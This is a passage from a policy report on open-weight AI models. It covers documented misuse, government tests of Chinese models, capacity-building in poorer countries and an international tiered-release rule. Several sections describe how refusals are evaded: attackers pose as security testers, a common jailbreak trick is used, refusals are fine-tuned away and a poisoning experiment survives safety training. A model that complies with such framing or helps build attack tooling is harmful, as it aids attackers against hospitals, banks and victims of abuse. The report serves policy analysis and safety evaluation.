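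If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer could have written that report. Investigators would have learned which model it used only by seizing a computer, finding a badly secured server or reading what the attackers wrote about themselves. Closed models therefore probably make up a larger share of known cases than of actual misuse, and a lack of reports about open models is weak evidence that they are not misused.

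The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Criminal use is probably even harder to track, because criminals, unlike most of these businesses, have a reason to hide it.

### Cyberattacks: documented incidents

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers connect a language model to automated hacking tools that security teams wrote to test their own defences. The NCSC said attacks had become cheaper largely because the hacking tools are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell access to a model without its developer's permission.

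The NCSC did not report how many attackers used each route. Resellers and weak safeguards on closed models both reduce the difference that openness makes. The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave them only abilities a typical attacker could already get. The tools did make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. Good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen.

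The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on which models attackers choose. The developer of ARTEX, one of these hacking tools, released it in July 2026 for authorised security tests, and by August criminals were using it against banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

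ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to an outside model, which can be closed, like Claude, or open-weight, like Kimi. Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the installations that attackers controlled. The FBI's explanation is that the Flash models are capable enough, are fairly cheap, and showed no visible safeguards when attackers presented the work as security testing.

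This is good evidence that attackers prefer models from a company that publishes its weights, but much weaker evidence that they need the weights. DeepSeek also offers its models through an online service, and the FBI's description of ARTEX as connecting to "external" providers fits a hosted service at least as well as a private copy. If the attackers used DeepSeek's service, DeepSeek could have logged and blocked them, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Low prices and weak refusals could explain the preference even if the attackers never downloaded the weights, although open weights may help keep prices low by letting several companies host the same model.

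The sample may also be unrepresentative, because attackers who hide their control panels may prefer other models. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX panels exposed to the internet, and the FBI thinks the true number of installations is much higher.

ARTEX also shows how hard it is to withdraw published files. Its developer took the code down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition still circulate.

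Closed models have also been misused in serious cases. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a lone hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Researchers knew which models he had used because they had obtained his working files. Lawfare argued that attackers could not simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, but that experts were already working faster with such models. The ARTEX attacks needed little human direction, so the first of these claims now looks too reassuring.

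| Case | Model | Open or closed | How investigators learned this |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 spying operation, 2025 | Claude | Closed | The developer's monitoring |
| Lone hacker, at least 14 companies | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Closed | The hacker's own files |
| ARTEX attacks, since August 2026 | Mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek Flash | Mostly open-weight, but it is unclear who hosted them | Analysis of attackers' installations |
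| Attacks reported by the NCSC, since September 2026 | Not named | Open models or resold access | Incident reports from organisations |

Nobody has published the count needed to express such cases as percentages. The best evidence that an attacker needed an open model would be the weights found on the attacker's computer, together with records showing that closed services had already refused or banned that attacker. None of the four cases includes this evidence.

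On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) noted that software makers were finding far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC's finding three weeks later suggests that Horne was right to worry. But his forecast was about AI in general, so it does not show how much open models will contribute.

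### Cyberattacks: government tests

CAISI, the American testing centre, had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models by the summer of 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Two months later, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, but behind the leading American models. In 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind in overall ability.

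CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model's safeguards. The model refused most of the 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused to write working attacks on known software flaws when the testers stated no malicious purpose. A criminal would therefore have little trouble avoiding refusals, even without modifying the weights.

Britain's AISI joined CAISI for the test of Kimi K3, which began before Moonshot published the weights. The table shows the main results.

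| Models tested | Hacking ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model | With a common trick for getting past refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Solved an estimated 32% of a set of hacking puzzles, level with the small closed model GPT-5.4 mini; GPT-5.5 solved 71% | Refused tasks set by AISI occasionally, but a few repeat attempts were enough |
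| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Solved 39% of the same puzzles | Refused most openly malicious requests, but no requests to write attack code |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Scored 32% on writing attack code, against 24% for GLM-5.2 | Did not stop the model from attempting attacks |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of writing attack code for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

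The testers also had K3 attempt the 32-step network attack that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built so that the attack could succeed. The test shows that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody has given it a way in, but not that it could break into a well-defended network such as a bank's.

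These scores can give a wrong idea of what a criminal could do. The testers switched off the filters around the closed American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with the filters on, so the practical gap between K3 and a closed service is probably smaller than the gap in the scores. CAISI left the open-weight models' trained refusals in place. Someone with the weights can remove those refusals, so CAISI's results show the least help that such a person could get.

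Weak safeguards are also partly a developer's choice. K3 helped with attacks before its weights were public, so an attacker could have got similar help from Moonshot's own service. The American models in the 2025 evaluation included the open-weight gpt-oss, so the evaluation did not simply compare open models with closed ones.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Howard Lutnick presented its DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The K3 results are harder to dismiss as American promotion because a British body helped produce them.

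### Biological and chemical weapons

Almost all the evidence on these weapons comes from tests. In the biological part of its 2025 gpt-oss study, OpenAI let its deliberately harmful version of the model search the web and compared it with o3, one of its closed models, and with other open-weight models.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was below OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests, but not by enough to add much to the capabilities people could already download. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it did test a harmfully altered version, which CAISI has not done for Chinese models.

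The comparison with o3 is now out of date because open models have improved since. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, so a detailed but wrong answer would count against the safeguards even though it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

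A recent test of a closed model illustrates a kind of correction that developers cannot make to weights they have already published. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests when the separate filters were off, although versions with the full set of safeguards refused them throughout. After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the set.

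Researchers also worry about specialised AI tools for biology, such as those that predict or design proteins. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, states that 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse. This figure does not count actual incidents.

A controlled trial could test whether openness matters here. Researchers would give people with little training harmless laboratory tasks that need skills similar to those used in dangerous work. One group would use an open model with its refusals removed, another an ordinary closed service, and a third only the internet. If the first group did clearly better than the other two, the open model would have provided extra help. No such trial appears to have been published for the strongest open models of 2026. A trial like this would also leave out some real obstacles,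 such as obtaining dangerous materials unnoticed.

### Sexual abuse images

The case that openness made a difference is strongest for sexual abuse images of children. Offenders can adapt open image models and run them at home, as can people who make fake sexual images of adults.

In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, studied a dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. IWF analysts assessed about 11,000 of these and found that nearly 3,000 broke British law. Offenders on the forum discussed openly available image models that they could download and use offline. In 2025 the IWF found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 the year before.

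In May 2024, American prosecutors charged a man in Wisconsin with using Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to produce thousands of illegal images. In February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation across 19 countries against a group that distributed AI-generated abuse images. The operation shows that the crime is widespread, but it does not help to compare open and closed models because Europol's announcement did not identify the model.

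A case would show that openness mattered if the offender used a downloaded model because closed services would have refused. The IWF's material comes close to showing this, since offenders discussed which tools worked for them and valued being able to work offline. But some closed services have failed to refuse. In January 2026 the IWF reported criminal images of girls that appeared to come from Grok, xAI's closed model. After a public outcry, xAI restricted the image feature on its own servers, whereas the makers of Stable Diffusion cannot restrict copies on offenders' computers.

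Openness has helped reduce this harm in one way. In 2023, Stanford researchers found more than a thousand confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. The researchers could find the images because the list was public. Developers who know about such images can filter them out before training. Outsiders cannot search a closed developer's training data in this way.

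### Fraud

The clearest test result on fraud comes from CAISI's work on DeepSeek. Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including romance scams that lead to fake investments, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The result does not show that any scammer used the model or earned more by doing so.

Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime reports that AI increasingly helps fraudsters write convincing messages in many languages and imitate real people. Police rarely learn which model the fraudsters used, because victims see only the message or hear only the voice.

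Sellers of criminal AI services apparently use whatever models work, whether or not they are open. The seller of WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals in 2023, reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open language model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold under the same name and found that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other on Grok. That year, Anthropic reported that a service for romance scammers with more than 10,000 monthly users offered Claude among its models.

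Nobody has published evidence that scammers moved to open models after closed services blocked them and then stole more, which investigators would need to show that openness increased fraud. The added harm may well be small, because fraudulent messages often look innocent. A closed service can refuse to write a fake bank warning, but it has little reason to refuse a friendly letter in good Korean, even if the sender plans to ask for money later.

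### Armed groups and other non-state actors

In November 2026, Lopez Conte of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) warned in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* that open-source AI is spreading among malicious non-state actors and that policy has not kept up. The work follows a UNIDIR project on the spread of AI, which planned one case study on open-source language models and another on commercial drones that fighters convert into weapons (UNIDIR, *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*).

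Converted drones leave much better evidence of misuse than open models do. An armed group has to buy each drone and carry it to the front, and investigators can trace parts from the wreckage. A group that downloads a model can copy it freely, and a propaganda text or attack plan may contain no sign of which model helped write it.

SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Sweden, lists influence operations, cyberattacks and weapons development as possible misuses of civilian AI, and treats the open release of highly capable models as an international security issue. These are reasons for concern about possible misuse by armed groups rather than records of actual misuse.

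Some of the better-documented cases involve closed models. Google told Australia's online safety regulator that in less than a year it had received 258 reports from users who suspected that its Gemini model was being used to make deepfake terrorist material. The reports were unconfirmed, but no company would have been collecting them for a downloaded model. Police in Las Vegas said that the man who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning it.

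The best-known military adaptation of an open model involves the Chinese state. In 2024, Reuters reported on a paper in which Chinese researchers, some from a military academy, described adapting an older Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission. Outsiders found out because the researchers published their work, which an armed group would have little reason to do.

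Convincing evidence that an armed group had misused an open model would probably come from a captured computer that held the model and a record of how the group had used it. Investigators would also have to show that the group could not have got the same help from a closed service or an ordinary web search. No public case meets that standard, and an army or intelligence service that finds such a computer may prefer to keep the discovery secret.

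## Do open models help poorer countries build AI capacity?

Open models have made it much cheaper to build a language model for a region that large companies neglect, and the smallest ones run on an ordinary laptop. It is much less clear that they have improved skills, businesses or public services in poorer countries. Some of the best-measured gains there came from closed models. A government without trained staff, good data and reliable power gains little from downloading an open model, and it is usually also less able to withstand misuse of open models.

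### Which steps openness affects

Most of the multilateral texts assume that access to models leads to capacity, but the United Nations scientific panel notes that access alone does not generate economic value. The panel describes a longer chain from technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes. Adoption means building AI into people's work, which takes skills, usable data, new routines and room to experiment. Diffusion is the spread of AI across firms, sectors and countries.

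Open weights mainly help poorer countries get access to AI models. They also help with part of adoption, because local developers can adapt a model to their own language and probably learn more by doing so than customers of a finished chatbot do. They help much less with the other stages of building AI capacity.

The panel's example from India shows how much the benefits of AI depend on the steps that follow its use. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved people's sight because an existing network of clinics made sure that patients were then treated.

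The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) makes the common argument that local developers save time and money by adapting a shared model. It also notes that 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, compared with 59% of all UN members. A strategy does not by itself create capacity, but a government without one has often not decided who would adapt the models.

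### Who uses open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama. Developers have published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen, according to Cheung and Wang.

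These figures count downloads by the country where the model's developer has its headquarters, not where the user is, so a Kenyan student who downloads Qwen adds one to the Chinese total.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, and a company's automated software tests can make the same request repeatedly. If a ministry downloads a model once and copies it to 500 offices, that counts as one download. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whose counts are inflated most by automated tests. Lambert and Brand still trust the broad trend because other measures of use show the same trend.

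Shares for Africa, Asia and Latin America are harder to establish. Stanford HAI points out that no one can centrally track all the copies people run on their own machines. Cheung and Wang describe uptake in Africa and Latin America as quick but give no shares. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that use of DeepSeek was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. The higher use probably reflects individuals using DeepSeek's free chatbot more than it reflects institutions running its weights, so it is better evidence of demand for cheap AI than of local capacity.

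Scientific papers give a better record of actual use, at least among researchers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000 that used a language model in the research. Among the 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight one. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote only a quarter of the 2026 papers but accounted for 44% of the growth since 2023. Of the papers with no visible link to China, an estimated 9% used Chinese open-weight models and 18.5% used other open-weight models. Most scientists outside China who chose a single family of models therefore still chose a closed one.

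### Singapore's SEA-LION

Singapore is rich, but its SEA-LION models also cover the languages of poorer neighbours, including Burmese, Indonesian and Vietnamese. AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds the models and publishes unusually detailed figures on the resources used to develop them.

In November 2025, AI Singapore released a regional model built on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported that Alibaba had trained the original on 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages and dialects. The regional model was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, less than 0.3% as much. Singapore could concentrate on this additional training because Alibaba had already paid for the original training and published the model.

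The switch was less final than the headline suggests. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists SEA-LION versions built on Llama, Google's Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus. In September 2026, AI Singapore switched again, building version 4.8 on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 models. The table gives scores for the larger version, with 120 billion parameters, from AI Singapore's technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026).

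| Language | Nvidia's model | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average | 49.3 | 63.4 |

The extra training helped most where Nvidia's model was weakest, which supports the claim that open weights let a region repair some of the neglect of its languages. Burmese remains far behind. The smaller, 30-billion-parameter version improved much less, and it scored slightly lower in Thai than one of the two Nvidia models it was compared with. AI Singapore runs the test itself, although native speakers help to write it. The scores measure tasks such as reasoning, summarising and following instructions, and do not show whether a farmer in Myanmar would get better advice.

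AI Singapore needed little computing power to train the models. The first stage used 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips for 114 hours on the smaller model and 187 hours on the larger one. The second stage used more chips, for 12 and 24 hours respectively.

*OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) reports that a university project trained a regional model for 180 hours on eight H200s for under $12,000, or about $8.30 per chip per hour. At that rate, the final training runs for SEA-LION v4.8, which used the same type of chip, would have cost roughly $38,000 for the smaller model and $72,000 for the larger one. These sums exclude salaries, data, failed attempts and Nvidia's spending on Nemotron. Singapore started its national programme with 70 million Singapore dollars (about $51 million), so computing for a single version is a tiny part of the budget.

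OpenSeal suggests that a university department can do useful work in this field. Its developers at the National University of Singapore started from OLMo 2, an English-language model whose makers also published the training data, and trained it further on sentences paired with their translations. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as other regional models of its size on tests of translation and common-sense reasoning.

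SEA-LION also powers a chatbot on AI Class ASEAN, a learning platform that the ASEAN Foundation runs with support from Google's charitable arm, according to Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026). The article gives no figures on what learners gained.

### Projects in Latin America and Africa

Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, presented Latam-GPT in February 2026 after working with institutions across Latin America. The first version cost about $550,000, which came mostly from the development bank CAF and the centre's own funds. The developers adapted a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using more than eight terabytes of mainly Spanish and Portuguese text, and want to add Indigenous languages later. The project was meant to make the region more independent, but it still relied on two American companies, Meta for the base model and Amazon for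 the cloud servers used in training.

In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI built its Sunflower models on Qwen 3 to cover 31 Ugandan languages, many of which large developers barely support. In 2025 Sunbird reported that Sunflower outperformed every other model at comprehension in most of the country's languages. Such a small organisation could hardly have achieved this if it had first had to train its own general model.

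Other African governments are at an earlier stage. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants that is trained on government data and runs on an IBM mainframe. Tanzania is developing a national model that start-ups could build on with either Chinese or American AI.

### What it costs to run a model

Developers can shrink a model by rounding its weights. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, while Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, needs 1.4 terabytes.

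An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten chips could just hold K3's weights. Providers usually rent these chips in servers of eight, so a ministry would need two servers, which would also leave memory for users' conversations. At the OpenSeal rate, renting both would cost about $3,200 a day, or nearly $1.2 million a year. Buying the servers would probably cost at least $600,000, before electricity, cooling and staff.

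The 8-billion-parameter model fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, which often costs less than $1,000. A rural clinic could run the model without an internet connection. It would be much less capable than K3, but that may not matter for filling in forms or translating simple instructions.

| | Kimi K3 | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights at 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 4 gigabytes |
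| Suitable machine | Two servers with eight H200 chips each | Laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory |
| Approximate cost | $3,200 a day to rent | Under $1,000 to buy |

SEA-LION falls between the two. The 27-billion-parameter version from May 2026 needs about 51 gigabytes of memory at its normal settings, according to AI Singapore's information page for the model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. One H200 can run it for about $200 a day at the same rate. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up only 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

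Rounding the weights can make a model perform worse, however. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* says the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of an earlier SEA-LION perform without significant loss. But researchers at the AI company Cohere found in 2024 that rounding reduced performance most in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. Rounding makes a model more affordable, but it may therefore reduce quality more for speakers of Burmese, Khmer and Amharic than for English speakers.

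For the largest models, a hosted service is usually cheaper. At K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, a ministry that gave citizens 20,000 answers a day, each 500 tokens long, would use 10 million output tokens and pay $150 a day. Renting two servers would be cheaper only if the ministry gave more than 400,000 such answers a day. This calculation leaves out the smaller charge for input tokens, which would lower the threshold somewhat, and the staff needed to run the servers, which would raise it.

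Open weights can help even a country that never downloads them, because customers there can switch to another host running the same model if theirs raises its prices or leaves the market. They still need a reliable internet connection and foreign currency, and they have to trust the host with their data.

### What studies have measured

The UN panel reports that health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and that similar support in English improved outcomes in Kenya. The panel does not say whether these tools used open models.

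At least one major Kenyan study of AI in health care used a closed model. In 2025, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health examined nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with an assistant based on GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it.

A trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye also used an OpenAI model. A standard chatbot improved their practice results in mathematics by 48%, and a version that gave hints instead of answers improved them by 127%. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the standard chatbot did worse than those who had worked without AI. Both tools ran on the same model, so the difference in practice results came from how each tool was designed to teach.

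Local adaptation seems to matter. The panel mentions a health assistant in one country's national app that was 93% accurate in the first assessment of patients, compared with 85% for a comparable foreign product. Open weights make such adaptation easier, although a developer can also adapt some closed models through their owners' services.

None of these results shows that a country needs open models to benefit from AI. A clinic could get the same help from a closed model as long as the supplier kept offering it at an affordable price. Holding the weights would help if the supplier left or raised its prices, but a short trial cannot measure that benefit.

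The panel also warns that economic research on AI concentrates on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so studies that isolate the effect of open models on firms or public services in poorer countries are probably rare. The evidence that open models help people build other models is much stronger than the evidence that they raise incomes or improve services.

### Dependence on somebody else's model

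A country that builds on open models still depends on foreign developers for new versions, but it can switch between them. AI Singapore has managed to change the base model for SEA-LION several times. It has a large team and a set of regional tests for comparing base models. A two-person start-up in Dar es Salaam without those resources may have to use whatever base model it already knows.

Switching can also bring new problems. Language models use a program called a tokeniser to split text into tokens. Nvidia's tokeniser breaks Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the one in the previous SEA-LION. A Khmer speaker who pays by the token would therefore pay about five times as much for the same text, and the model could take in only about a fifth as much at once. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokeniser because replacing it would have meant changing other parts of the model.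 Nvidia's choice therefore puts Khmer speakers at a disadvantage, though presumably not on purpose.

Small regional models also depend on large ones for training. AI Singapore trained the May version partly on the outputs of a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, and version 4.8 with the help of an Nvidia model with 550 billion. If developers stopped publishing large models, the small ones that poorer countries can afford to run would probably improve more slowly.

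### Slanted or tampered models

Officials in several countries told Capelouto that they were wary of Chinese models because the training data is undisclosed and the answers follow the Chinese government's position on sensitive subjects. In one test, an assistant built on DeepSeek for semiconductor policy research gave answers that included Chinese views on Taiwan's chip industry.

Western models have biases too. The analyst Samm Sacks argues that Chinese open models do not all censor alike, and that some answer questions abroad that they might refuse in China. Fine-tuning can reduce a bias, but only after someone has found it in the languages people use.

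Deliberate tampering would be harder to find. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which corrupting 0.1% of the training data caused harmful behaviour that survived later safety training. They therefore consider models with undisclosed training data risky for government work. The same worry applies to closed models, whose users can inspect even less.

### Weaker safeguards and greater exposure

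The UN panel reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. The people who design safeguards may also be unfamiliar with local harms. For example, a filter designed for fake emails from American banks could miss an East African scam that uses a mobile-money service and a message in a local language.

Adapting a model does not automatically fix this. AI Singapore warns that its May version "has not been aligned for safety" and tells developers to do that work themselves. A well-funded bank can do this, but a small charity that wants a chatbot for farmers may not know how.

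Poorer countries also have fewer means to limit the damage from misuse. The panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable because its local defences are weaker and it relies on foreign software. Countries with few online services offer attackers fewer targets, although mobile money is common even in some very poor ones.

Refusing open models does little to protect a country from their misuse, because criminals in other countries can download them anyway. The country would keep most of the risk and lose the benefits, which grow with its ability to use AI. The countries with the least capacity may therefore gain the least from open models and have the most trouble coping with their misuse. That is a good reason to pay for digital defences and training together with access.

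### What else could close the gap

Open models are one of several ways to get AI to poorer countries, and most of the others work better in combination with them.

| Option | What a country gets | What it still needs | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model on its own machines | Lasting use of one version | Computers, power and staff | Nobody, for that version |
| Open model from a hosted service | Use without buying chips, often with a choice of hosts | Internet, foreign currency and trust in the host | The host, though others may offer the same model |
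| Subsidised closed model | A stronger model at a low price | Internet and trained users | The company or its government |
| Shared computing | Machines for adapting and running models | Models, data and staff | The partners or their suppliers |
| Global Fund on AI | Money for skills, data and computing | Its own budget once the grants end | The donors |

Subsidised access is the quickest option for a school or clinic that only wants a working tool. The panel suggests preferential access and computing credits could also support local developers. But users learn little about building models this way, and they may face the full price once they depend on the service.

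Countries that can download open weights may still lack the computing power to use them, and sharing computing resources can help. Chatham House proposes that groups of countries pool their machines and expertise. It points to an African "AI factory" initiative that charges in local currencies, whereas a cloud bill in dollars rises whenever the local currency falls. Brazil's AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners.

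UN agencies have begun several projects of this kind. In October 2026 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the GSMA, an association of mobile network operators, agreed to improve access to computing in Africa (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). In the same month the UNDP and the African Development Bank began carrying out a larger initiative in five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). It is too early to judge the results.

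The proposed Global Fund on AI is more ambitious. UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion in a 2025 report, then set the target at $3 billion in a speech in New Delhi in February 2026 (United Nations transcript). The fund would start with countries that have almost no computing power, data or AI specialists. Over two to four years, it would help them reach a basic level of skills, data and computing, including the ability to reuse existing models. The fund would complement open models, which are much easier to reuse.

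The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If they shared the fund equally, each would receive between $11 million and $33 million, less than Singapore committed to its language-model programme alone. According to the report, the fund would probably begin with a smaller group. Even $11 million, though, could pay for several servers and train a good number of specialists in a country that has neither.

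Raising the money may be harder than spending it. Contributions would be voluntary, and one idea is for technology companies to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. The United Nations report cites as a model the charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge took almost two decades to raise about $2.5 billion. An African summit in 2025 announced a $60 billion fund for AI, but the report warns that several such announcements did not identify a source of funding. Even if that fund reached every African country, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements.

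The report proposes that the Global Fund pay out some of its grants only when projects reach agreed results, and that it publish yearly findings and independent evaluations. If the evaluators also recorded whether each project used open models or closed services, governments could compare the cost and results of the two.

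## What could an international agreement on open-weight models require, and could it be enforced?

An agreement could require the strongest models to pass shared tests before developers publish their weights. Member states could enforce this rule on their own companies fairly well, because publication is visible and other governments can then test the model themselves. They could not stop a developer in a state outside the agreement, or recall weights that people had already downloaded. The rule would mainly give people time to repair weak computer systems before criminals get a model that can attack them.

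*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Governments are unlikely to agree to a complete ban, since 14 of those that spoke in Geneva in July supported open models and none opposed them. A complete ban would also cover small models, such as a translation model on a clinic's laptop. Most proposals therefore limit only the most capable models.

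### Shared tests before release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should show that a release is safe before they open a model. One company can now withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after little testing. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical or biological weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those scores are weak evidence of weapons risk, and without a common test nobody could tell whether R1 posed the same danger.

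Under the proposal, government AI safety institutes would set capability thresholds, meaning test results above which stricter rules apply. A developer could present a "safety case", which combines precise claims about the model, evidence for them and an argument connecting the two. Chemists, biologists and security experts would help design the tests. Özcan and colleagues cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific board regularly reviews new chemistry that could affect its treaty.

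Experts may disagree about where a threshold belongs. Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports on AI and biological weapons. Both concluded that AI could not yet create such a weapon without human expertise. One, which studied specialised design tools, found limited abilities, but the other warned that general language models were rapidly approaching expert level.

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish green models with ordinary documentation. They should release yellow models in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of red ones. A model's zone depends on what it can do after tampering, who could use it and where, and how well society can withstand the harm.

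It is hard to base an international rule on how well societies can defend against misuse, because defences differ between countries. The same model might be tolerable in a country with well-defended hospitals and intolerable in one without, but once the weights are published they are available in both. If members set the threshold for the country with the weakest defences, few strong models could be released, but if they set it for the richest country, poorer countries would carry a risk that others had accepted for them.

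### One model under a tiered-release rule

Suppose a company in Country A, a member state, has finished Model X and plans to publish its weights. The members base their cyber threshold on the 32-step simulated network attack from the British tests. A model crosses the threshold if it completes the attack in at least half of its attempts once someone has removed its refusals. In July 2026 the two most reliable closed models reached that success rate, but Kimi K3 did not.

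The company first fine-tunes a copy of X to remove its refusals, as a criminal would, and the copy completes the attack in six attempts out of ten. Ten attempts are too few for a decision like this. A model with a true success rate of 40% would still succeed five or more times about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short of five about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, the chance of each error drops to about 2% or 3%. One hundred attempts would cost $4,600 at the British estimate of $46 for a long run with GLM-5.2, which is trivial for a company that can train such a model.

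Country A's safety institute then repeats the test with full access to the weights, and an institute from another member state checks the result. Tse and colleagues recommend full-access audits for open-weight models because testers limited to sending requests can establish only a lower bound on what the model could do after tampering.

Only Country A has legal power over the company, so its regulator decides. Other members can read the results and object. The members could instead let a joint board decide, but the United States and China would be unlikely to let foreigners veto their companies' products. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, which is a guide for developers, the company itself would decide.

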